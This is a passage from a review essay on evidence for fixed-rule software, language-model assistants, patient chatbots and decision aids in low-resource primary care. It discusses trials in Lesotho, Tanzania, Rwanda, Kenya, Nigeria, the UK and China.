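Each of these trials tested the software as part of a package, and none had a comparison group that received the rest of the package without the software.

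| Study | Users of the program | What else they had | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesotho, both trials | Lay village workers | Drugs to prescribe, two extra days of training | Workers with the same tablet for keeping records, who referred patients to a clinic |
| ePOCT+ in Tanzania and Rwanda | Nurses and clinical officers | Extra tests, mentoring, feedback on their prescribing | Usual care, with a tablet for keeping records |
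| Screening tool in Rwanda | Community health workers | Training in the tool | Paper forms a year earlier |

The Rwandan screening study comes closest to changing only the software, but it also has the weakest design.

In Lesotho, the drugs were probably essential. Gerber and colleagues note that earlier programmes in which community health workers helped people with high blood pressure had little or no effect unless they included medication. In some of the successful ones, doctors prescribed the pills and community health workers delivered them. The software may have made it safe to leave out the doctor, but the trial did not test whether workers could prescribe without the software. Since the treatment was one pill in two strengths, a printed card might have worked nearly as well.

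Supervision was always present and may have mattered too. The Lesotho workers met clinic staff every month and collected their drugs at the same time. Their tablets worked offline but regularly sent data to a server, where the study team could look for problems.

The evidence that the extra tests helped is better for ePOCT+. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* (2017) describes a trial in Tanzania that compared an earlier version of ePOCT+ with a program based on the WHO guidelines alone. Both groups had software, and Tan and colleagues report that the added C-reactive protein test and other changes to the rules affected antibiotic use. They also credit the mentoring, which let clinics compare their prescribing with one another's. A ministry that bought only the software should expect a smaller effect.

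If a village health worker received a local model along with drugs, training and monthly supervision, her patients would probably do better even if the model contributed nothing. To find out what the model adds, researchers would have to give a comparison group the same drugs, training and supervision, with a fixed-rule program or a printed card in place of the model.

### Fixed rules or a language model

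Fixed rules limit how wrong the advice can be. For high blood pressure, the Lesotho program could suggest only one pill, in either of two strengths. It could not have recommended a tenth of the right dose, as one small language model did with penicillin. The program could still give bad advice if the worker entered a wrong reading or if nobody noticed a bad rule before it was used.

A fixed-rule program also prompts the worker for details she might not think to mention. If a mother mentions only her child's cough, the program still displays the question about convulsions. A language model relies mostly on what the worker types, so she needs to know which details matter. Developers can instruct the model to begin with questions, but the questions may vary from one use to the next.

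Fixed rules fit some patients badly. Gerber and colleagues acknowledge that people with diabetes or kidney disease would have benefited from a different type of blood pressure drug, which their program didn't offer. Adding more branches would help those patients but make the program harder to build and use. In Rwanda, 32% of the workers complained that the screening tool was rigid or lacked features. A language model can, at least in principle, take an unusual combination of illnesses into account, and it can answer a patient who asks why she needs pills when she feels well.

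Neither kind of program can examine the patient. In Tanzania, observers recorded whether clinicians checked each child for 14 important symptoms and signs. Clinicians checked 46% of them in the ePOCT+ clinics and 26% in the others. Even at the higher rate, any program that relies on the worker's findings gets less than half of the information it needs.

The midwife's question about magnesium sulfate is well suited to fixed rules. She could enter the three signs, and a program small enough for any smartphone would show whether to withhold the next dose. A language model would be more useful to her for questions that no rule covers, but those are also the questions where she is least able to tell whether its answer is right.

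## Language models as assistants to health workers

A language model can at least attempt the questions that no fixed rule covers. How much it helps also depends on the health worker, who chooses what to tell it and which suggestions to follow. Researchers have studied such assistants in Rwanda, Kenya and Nigeria. The models did very well in tests of their written answers, but the benefits were smaller in studies closer to actual patient care. All of these models ran on powerful servers, so the results don't apply directly to a model on the midwife's phone.

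### Health workers' questions in Rwanda

In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers in four districts to record questions about patients like those they usually see. After a day's training in how to describe a case, the workers sent in 7,143 spoken questions in Kinyarwanda. Nurses accepted 5,609 of them and rejected the rest for reasons such as missing facts that a doctor would need.

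Local doctors, senior nurses and five language models answered the questions. For a random sample of 506 questions, six other doctors then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, such as accuracy, omissions, possible harm and fit with Rwandan conditions. In English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53. Gemini beat the local doctors by an average of 0.83 points. The weakest model, Meditron-70B, averaged 3.99 and still beat the clinicians.

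The clinicians scored worst for leaving out important information. Their answers were short, and a doctor advising a colleague may reasonably skip what both already know. The models also received unusually good questions, because linguists had corrected every transcript against the recording. A worker with a sick child in front of her would describe the case less carefully, and she might not follow the advice.

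Meditron's answers in Kinyarwanda were unusable. The average score of the other four models fell by only 0.15 points in that language, which still left them ahead of the clinicians. Meditron was the only model the team hosted itself. It ran on two data-centre chips, and even at 4 bits per parameter it would need about 35 GB of memory. It dates from 2023, and newer small models may handle more languages. But Gemini's small drop in score is no reason to expect a small drop from a model that fits on a phone.

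Kinyarwanda also takes more computing than English. The models processed about 30% more text fragments per question, which raised the cost of an answer from 0.35 to 0.44 cents. On a phone, the extra fragments would slow the answer. Translating the question into English first could introduce more errors. Linguists left 96% of GPT-4o's translations unchanged, but only 21% of those by a Rwandan company's translation software.

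The models were much cheaper than paying a doctor, which cost $5.43 per question. But a health service would lose most of those savings if it had experts check every answer. The study paid the experts who marked answers $9.17 per assessment. Even at a tenth of that price, checking one answer per working day for each of Rwanda's 60,000 or so community health workers would cost over $13 million a year.

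PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) announced another Rwandan study, which uses real consultations. Researchers record workers talking to patients and give the transcripts to language models, but the workers never see the models' advice. Miller's figures on referral decisions, mentioned earlier, seem to come from this study. If so, models that easily outperformed doctors at writing answers were no better than village health workers at deciding whom to refer.

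### Fewer errors in the records of Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs private clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers see most of the patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the patient's electronic record whenever the clinician finishes a section. A green mark means the model found no problem, and a yellow one means there is advice the clinician can open. A red alert covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but she can still reject the advice.

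Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two halves over 39,849 visits. The paper reports that total, but its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how many fewer errors the doctors found in the records of clinicians who had the tool.

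| Kind of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks | Visits per error avoided in those seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 14 |

The first-month reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. During that month, slow software delayed many of the alerts, and clinicians often left red ones unresolved. Penda then fixed the software and began coaching. Managers told each clinician how often they left a visit with a red alert unresolved and how they ranked among colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell to about 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the group whose alerts the software recorded but didn't display. A clinic that bought the model without similar software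 fixes and coaching might get little from it.

The tool also did not prevent most errors. The published reductions imply that the doctors who rated the visits found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

A bigger problem is that the doctors saw only the records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end, notes averaged about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. Some of the fall in history-taking errors may come from clinicians writing down questions they had always asked. That explanation works less well for treatment, because the doctors also found fewer wrong drugs.

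Korom and colleagues also had AI models rate the records. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. One possible explanation raised in the paper is that clinicians had learned to write notes that a language model rates highly. This possibility is a reason for caution about any test in which one AI model grades another, including the tests of MAM-AI.

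When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Of those who had received an inappropriate drug, 7.9% did so, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones, perhaps because patients were pleased to get an antibiotic even when they didn't need it.

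### The randomised trial

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues was a better test of whether patients benefit. It ran at Penda from April to July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had AI Consult. Researchers phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Kenyan family doctors, who didn't know which group a patient was in, then decided whether the treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned hospital visit, harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong drug, and death.

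Treatment failed slightly more often for patients whose clinician had the model (102 of 4,693, or 2.2%) than for those whose clinician didn't (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with the model, at 0.77 times the odds without it. The 95% interval was 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial found no clear difference.

The two results can point in opposite directions because the trial randomised clinicians and not patients, and the clinicians with the model were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the model and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If one clinic has sicker patients, whichever group has more of its patients there will look worse. An invented example with two clinics shows how this works:

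| Treatment failures | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics together | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

Patients whose clinicians use the model do better in each clinic but worse overall, because three-quarters of them attend the clinic with more failures. The adjusted figure in the Kenyan trial allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians, and it is the better estimate because patient numbers at Zimmerman and Pipeline are unbalanced. Still, the result changes direction after adjustment, so it depends heavily on the statistical model being right and is weak evidence of a benefit.

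The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was a lot to expect from advice alone. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

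The records improved again. Doctors reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the model. The results for diagnosis and completeness were similar. But Agweyu and colleagues found little change in what clinicians did for particular conditions. Clinicians with the model prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients, compared with 79% for clinicians without it. ePOCT+ had a much larger effect in Tanzania, though it came with extra tests and mentoring. Clinicians with the model started treatment for 17% of patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, compared with 24% for clinicians without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

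The trial may have missed benefits that take longer than two weeks to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, he might well have seemed no worse 14 days later. A single case can't show how often this happens, or how often healthy children are referred to a specialist because of an alert.

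The model was also cheap, at four cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient after adjustment. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often, so they may have chosen cheaper ones.

To check the model's safety, doctors reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and judged 91.8% safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, including 1.1% in the worst category. None of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions during the trial appeared to result from the model's advice. But the trial was too small to detect rare harms, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that it does not prove care with the model is as safe as care without it.

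### Nigerian physicians who had met the patients

A record can't show that the clinician missed a swollen liver or misunderstood the patient's complaint. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* describes an attempt to avoid this problem at two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria. Community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma, saw 660 patients and wrote a plan for each, covering diagnosis, tests and drugs. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. A physician then examined each patient independently and provided the actual treatment.

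Later, the physician rated the worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which. In the early weeks, a software error always showed physicians the original plan first, so the ratings below come from the about 450 patients whose plans appeared in random order. Nobody treated a patient on the model's advice, so the study measures the quality of decisions, not their effect on health.

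The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans. The share was 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans, which could easily be chance. The model reduced the share of plans that left out a needed drug by only 2.5 points, from 38%, but it led workers to order more useless tests, from 8 per 100 patients to 10. It made no difference to missing or wrong diagnoses.

The workers had a much higher opinion of the model. They changed the drugs for 54% of patients after reading its comments, and after 95% of visits they said it had helped them provide better care. The makers of a new tool often publish a user survey first, and by that measure the model would have looked like a great success.

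Academic doctors who read the records of 59 patients also preferred the revised plans. The researchers had selected these patients mostly because the physician had rated the original plan very badly or the two plans very differently. According to the academic doctors, the model cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met the same patients found a fall of only 4 points, which could be chance.

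Much of the disagreement seems to be about high blood pressure. The model often told workers to deal with it, even though the model's instructions made it a low priority unless the patient had signs of severe heart disease. The academic doctors thought this advice valuable. The physicians may have known that the patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking pills. They could still be wrong, since untreated high blood pressure can kill people years later. The Lesotho trial suggests that treating it is worthwhile if somebody keeps supplying the pills.

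Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Study staff offered tests for malaria, urinary infections and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. These and the physicians' own tests found 79 cases. The table totals the results for the three conditions.

| Who made the plan | Cases the plan would have tested for (of 79) | Tests ordered for patients without the condition |
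|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 19 | 362 |
| Worker with the model | 20 | 376 |
| Physician | 16 | 156 |

With the model's help, workers found one more case but ordered 14 more needless tests. A urine test cost only about 50 cents, so the extra testing may be worthwhile, but the gain is very small. The physicians ordered far fewer needless tests, but they also missed most of the cases, so their plans are an imperfect standard for judging the workers' plans.

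Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), who ran the study, conclude that this kind of support is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. Their conclusion seems fair for a tool like theirs, which comments on a finished plan. The workers also said they would normally have sent 77% of these patients to a physician, so many of the cases were beyond what they usually handle alone.

### How well workers filter the advice

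Having a trained person make the final decision, a safeguard developers often cite, protects patients from wrong advice only if that person can tell good advice from bad. In Nigeria, the model made 3.8 suggestions per patient. About 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. The workers followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away.

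If the physician's plan is the standard and every suggestion matters equally, the effect of the advice is

net improvement per patient = good suggestions × share followed − bad suggestions × share followed

The Nigerian workers took up about 0.74 good suggestions and 0.44 bad ones per patient, a difference of 0.30. Suppose a weaker model gave as many bad suggestions as this one gave good ones, and as many good suggestions as this one gave bad ones. If the workers followed good and bad advice at the same rates as before, they would take up 0.49 good suggestions and 0.66 bad ones per patient, and their plans would get worse.

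If workers followed suggestions at random, the model would have to give more good suggestions than bad ones to help patients overall. With the workers' filtering in this study, it would have to give at least nine good suggestions for every ten bad ones. The workers' judgement therefore protected patients only slightly more than chance would have.

They were better at telling good suggestions from bad on some subjects. For drugs, they followed 52% of the good suggestions and 35% of the bad ones. For laboratory tests, the shares were 48% and 45%. These figures are approximate because an AI model, GPT-5, sorted the suggestions, and the physicians' own plans had flaws. The figures still suggest that a worker is better at checking advice on subjects she knows well, but she is most likely to ask for help with subjects she knows less well.

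Workers also reported a mistake by the model in only 0.5% of visits, although over half of them said at the end that it sometimes made mistakes. Reporting one meant writing an explanation, which probably put them off. A health ministry that relied on such reports would think the model much safer than it was.

The opposite failure, rejecting good advice, was common at Penda. Although 92% of the red alerts the doctors reviewed were sound, clinicians followed only 19.5% of them fully and another 57.3% in part. The doctors considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. In the earlier Penda study, an infant with a fever and low oxygen died after the model produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The clinician may not have seen them, because red alerts didn't display reliably in the first weeks.

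With a strong model, this second kind of failure can waste most of the potential benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have gained so little because they asked poor questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression, but the experiment didn't establish the cause.

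Doctors may gain more from a language model if they are first trained in AI. LUMS, a university in Pakistan, reports that in a randomised trial of 58 doctors by its researchers, those with GPT-4o averaged 71% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those using conventional resources. According to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all of the doctors had first received training in AI, including language models. That may explain why they gained so much more than doctors in the GPT-4 trial, although the trials also differed in other ways. Both trials measured reasoning, not patients' health.

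A health worker's check is therefore worth having, but it may not catch most errors. The check matters more when the model is weak, because more of the advice is wrong. A nurse who reads that an adult with syphilis needs 250,000 units of penicillin can catch the error only if she knows the correct dose or looks it up. A fixed rule that compares each suggested dose with a table would be a better safeguard than her memory.

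### Do the results carry over to local models?

A model running on a phone will probably perform worse. MAM-AI gave potentially harmful answers in 15.7% of test cases, while doctors found 4.2% of Penda's red alerts unsafe or inappropriate. The two tests used different tasks and judges, so the true gap may be larger or smaller. But a model that must rely on its own limited knowledge to recommend treatment will probably make more bad suggestions than GPT-4o did, and the workers in Nigeria would have followed about a third of them.

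Speed is another problem. AI Consult produced about 7.5 responses per visit, usually in under three seconds each. MAM-AI needed 43 seconds per answer, so the same number of responses would take over five minutes. Shorter answers would be quicker, but many alerts would still arrive after the nurse had explained the treatment to the patient. In Penda's testing, clinicians were reluctant to change a treatment they had already explained.

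The nurse would probably have to ask the local model for help instead. Penda tried that with an earlier version of AI Consult, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. A tool she has to ask also can't help when she doesn't realise she has missed something, as with the boy's heart defect.

Penda's coaching would also be hard to reproduce offline. Penda's managers could see thousands of alerts a day and how each clinician responded to them. If supervisors collected the records on their visits instead, the feedback would come late, and someone would still have to study the records.

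However, the cloud models in these studies are now old. AI Consult used GPT-4o, and a 3B model with a good retrieval system beat GPT-4o on the surgical questions mentioned earlier. If a model running on a phone could match GPT-4o at checking a patient's record, the Kenyan results would be a reasonable guide to the quality of its advice, though not to its speed or to how nurses would use it. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by running a local model on stored Penda records and having doctors compare its alerts with GPT-4o's.

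The strongest argument for a local model is that the people who would use it have worse alternatives. A nurse who has never treated eclampsia could gain more from a mediocre answer than a Penda clinical officer in Nairobi gains from a good one. Penda regularly audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, and an earlier fixed-rule system had already helped raise their compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Treatment failed for only 2% of patients, which left little room for improvement. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the same tool might do more good in a less well-equipped clinic.

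A bad baseline strengthens the case for a tool only if the tool corrects the mistakes that local workers make. In the Nigerian study, nearly two-thirds of the workers' plans contained an error, which left far more room for improvement than at Penda, but the model barely reduced that share. Better information from the workers would have solved only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the model the physician's notes on the patient's symptoms and signs instead of the worker's, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

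A remote clinic may also lack the drug or test that the model recommends, in which case even correct advice can make no difference. A local model is more promising for problems that a worker can act on at once but may not recognise or remember how to treat. For many of these, though, a fixed rule would work just as well, as with magnesium sulfate.

None of the published tests of MAM-AI, HelpMum's assistant, Aletheia or EaseHealth measured whether patients became healthier. The evidence for these local models is therefore limited to tests of their answers and results from cloud models, which have not yet shown a clear benefit to patients.

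Researchers could begin by testing whether health workers notice a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a Pakistani trial that gave some doctors deliberately wrong AI advice and others correct advice. A similar experiment could show midwives a local model's answers, including a few known errors, and count how many of the errors they catch. It would need no patients and could take place before anyone used the app in a clinic.

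A trial that measures patients' health might be easier in a poorly served area than it was in Nairobi, because a trial needs far fewer patients to detect the same proportional reduction in treatment failures when failures are common. If treatment failed for 20% of patients instead of 2%, the trial would need less than a tenth as many patients.

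## Patients who use a chatbot or a decision aid on their own

A health worker can reject some of a model's bad advice. A patient alone with a phone has to describe the problem, judge the answer and decide what to do, usually without medical training. Many people already use cloud models this way. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of the people who used AI for this, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

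Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people assess medical problems with a chatbot's help in a study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache on a night out, and agreed on the best response to each. Participants imagined being the patient, chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had in mind. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Their answer about conditions counted as correct if it included one from a list by four other doctors.

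The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they received the full text of a scenario, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, so probably a little under half of the control group succeeded.

The models made no clear difference to where people would have gone for care. On their own, the models chose the right response 56.3% of the time, but people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. People who had used GPT-4o were still more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions. The Nigerian health workers were similarly enthusiastic about a tool that barely improved their plans.

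### Where the right answers got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with people, compared with 95% when given the whole scenario. One reason is that people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the user's first message was incomplete, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later.

A missing detail can completely change a chatbot's advice. Two people described symptoms of the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked the second person how the headache began.

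The larger loss came afterwards, when people didn't use what the model had given them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. People's final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were right, barely better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. One reason may be that some people judged the advice by how confident it seemed.

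The result is roughly the product of three numbers:

share of people who name a relevant condition ≈ share the model gets right with all the facts × share of those that survive the conversation × share of those that the user adopts

Multiplying these figures (0.95 × 0.72 × 0.50) suggests that about 34% of users would name a relevant condition. This is approximate, since some people will have thought of the right condition themselves. If a local model got only 70% right with all the facts, and the other two figures stayed the same, about 25% of its users would name a relevant condition. But if a better-designed app raised those two figures to 0.85 each, about 51% would. A weak model in a well-designed app could therefore help people more than a strong model in an ordinary chat window.

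Developers can't measure these losses with the usual tests. In several cases, a model answered over 80% of exam questions on a condition correctly, but fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did best on different scenarios than real people did. A developer who tests a local model only on written cases or simulated patients could badly overestimate how much it will help.

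### How much of this applies to someone offline

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. More medical knowledge would not have helped much, because the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given all the facts. Newer models could still help more if their questions are better or their advice is clearer. A model that fits on a phone may lack those improvements.

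The participants were also acting. A real patient can say where it hurts and has a stronger reason to take the conversation seriously, but may also be frightened, in pain or looking after a crying child. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

The most important difference is that the control group had the internet. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often that of the NHS, the British health service. A villager with no signal can't do this, so a model worse than the NHS website might still be better than what the villager has. The study can't show whether it would be, because nobody in it had to manage without any help.

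People make some good decisions without help. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites four studies in which laypeople correctly judged how urgently a patient needed care 47% to 62% of the time.

The control group's success also suggests a simpler offline tool. A few hundred clearly written health pages with a search box would fit on almost any smartphone and wouldn't need a language model. Tests of a local chatbot for patients should compare it with such a library as well as with no tool at all.

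### Trials with real patients

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Google randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app, who had real symptoms, to five versions of a chatbot. One version used Gemini 2.0 Flash as an ordinary chatbot and let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

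The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate. A list counted as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the one the person reported getting from a health professional. The two versions that worked from a standard list of questions doctors learn in training were right 77.5% of the time. The two that chose their own questions were right 72.1% of the time, but the difference could be due to chance. A small model may be poor at deciding what to ask, but these results suggest it could work from a standard list instead.

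The study covers only the first of the two losses. Breda and colleagues measured whether the chatbot's list contained the right diagnosis, but didn't check whether users understood the list or made better decisions. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and people who see a doctor may have different illnesses from those who don't. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with people more like those who might need a local model. The trial had 2,113 participants in 11 Chinese provinces, 59% of them in rural areas. Patients, carers and health workers helped design the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o mini, a cloud model. It asked patients about their symptoms and history before suggesting diagnoses and tests.

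Li and colleagues ran a trial of short lessons on how to use a chatbot, with videos of 30 seconds or less. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the results can't show whether it was better than no chatbot. Assessors read the conversations and scored how aware people were of their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without. People over 40 gained twice as much as younger people, but rural residents gained less than urban ones (0.53 points against 0.73).

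The lessons didn't change how people rated themselves. Both groups rated their own awareness at over 3.7 on average, well above the assessors' scores. So a patient who feels well informed after using a chatbot may not be.

Li and colleagues also compared the chatbot's conversations with 110 recorded visits to ordinary clinics. Assessors gave the chatbot an average of 4.13 for diagnosis and the clinics 2.86. But the patients were different, and the clinicians examined 39% of theirs, and transcripts capture examinations badly. Li and colleagues also report that all the chatbot's answers were safe and free of invented facts. Other studies have found much worse results, so the checks probably missed some errors.

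*Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them* describes two experiences that would be useful to anyone designing an offline tool. An older woman told the team that her biggest fear was not knowing how to start the conversation, and her comment led to one of the videos, which would work just as well on a phone with no connection. In an early test in the mountains, only four of ten people could finish a consultation because the network was so poor. The team reduced the amount of data the chatbot needed and added some offline functions, and after that 98% of consultations in a technical test finished.

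In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use a chatbot before seeing a specialist, either alone or with help from staff, or not to use one. The chatbot took the patient's history and wrote a report for the specialist. According to the team's article *Why building AI for healthcare requires stakeholders, not just a dataset*, consultations became nearly 29% shorter and patients had a better experience. This is good evidence that patients can give a chatbot useful information, but a specialist still made the decisions, so someone with no specialist to see would have only the report.

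### Do consumer chatbots miss emergencies?

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The versions differed in details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once.

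The 64 responses behind that figure came from only four cases, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses about more obvious emergencies, such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, the chatbot made no errors of this kind.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six other cloud models. The original test had required the chatbot to pick one of four letters and forbidden it to ask questions. With those instructions, the six models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses to the four emergency cases. The figure was 50% when they answered patient-style messages in ordinary prose, and 21% when they answered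 the same messages with a single letter.

Most of the apparent failures in the prose answers were less serious than the score suggests. All of them recommended care within a day or two, usually the same day, and many told the patient to go to hospital immediately if a test result or symptom got worse. The scoring system had no category for such advice, so it counted the advice as too slow. I think this makes the 52% figure a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health endangers people, although it doesn't show that the product is safe.

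Conditional advice is less useful to a patient in a remote village. In about 60% of the prose answers, the decision to seek more urgent care depended on information the model didn't have, such as a blood sugar reading. A patient without a glucose meter can't follow that advice, and one told to "be seen today" may have to leave before the last bus.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on questions about respiratory symptoms and found fewer errors, but large differences between models. In 50 responses to high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency four times, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight times and Grok 4.1 eleven times. If strong cloud models differ this much, nobody should assume that a phone-sized model is safe without testing it on the same kind of cases.

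False alarms are also a problem. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of its responses to cases that patients could have managed at home. An unnecessary visit might waste an afternoon in a city, but a villager could lose several days' income.

### Decision aids

A *patient decision aid* is a leaflet, video or program that sets out the benefits and harms of each of a patient's options and helps the patient work out which matter most to them. A typical one might help a man decide whether to have a test for prostate cancer. Unlike the chatbots in these studies, it deals with one decision, and experts can check everything in it before anyone uses it.

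The evidence is much stronger for decision aids than for chatbots. Cochrane's latest review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. The comparison groups received general information at most, and sometimes nothing.

| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
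| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% less likely | High |
| Informed choice that fits the patient's own values | 1.75 times as likely | Moderate |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | High |

These are easier goals than the ones Bean and colleagues set. A leaflet that explains the risks of an operation should raise scores on questions about those risks. The patient usually knows what the problem is, has time to think, and can talk to a clinician. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* describes the aids as a supplement to the consultation, not a replacement. The trials therefore don't show that a decision aid would work for someone with no clinician, or that it would make people healthier.

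The benefits are less certain for people who find health information hard to read. *Addressing health literacy in patient decision aids* reports that people with lower health literacy knew less in 14 of 16 studies. *Do Interventions Designed to Support Shared Decision-Making Reduce Health Inequalities?* is more encouraging, reporting that knowledge rose among disadvantaged patients in all 11 studies that measured it. Five studies also compared these patients with better-educated ones. The gap between the groups tended to disappear in three of them, particularly when the material suited weaker readers, but low literacy was still a barrier in the other two.

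According to *Prioritizing Equity in Design and Implementation of Consumer-Facing Digital Resources*, reviews of digital aids for preventing heart disease found that the text was too difficult for people with lower literacy. Simple language may not be enough. *Impact of a web‐based breast cancer surgery decision aid on knowledge* reports a trial of an aid with plain language, pictures and videos in American clinics that treat many poor patients. The aid made no difference to what patients knew, but relatively few of them had looked at it, and the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted the trial.

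### Giving a small model a narrower job

Decision aids avoid both losses that Bean and colleagues found. The aid starts from a known decision, so the patient doesn't need to know which symptoms to mention. The patient also doesn't have to pick the right suggestion out of several wrong ones. A tool that helps people decide whether to seek care still has to ask about symptoms, but it can choose which questions to ask.

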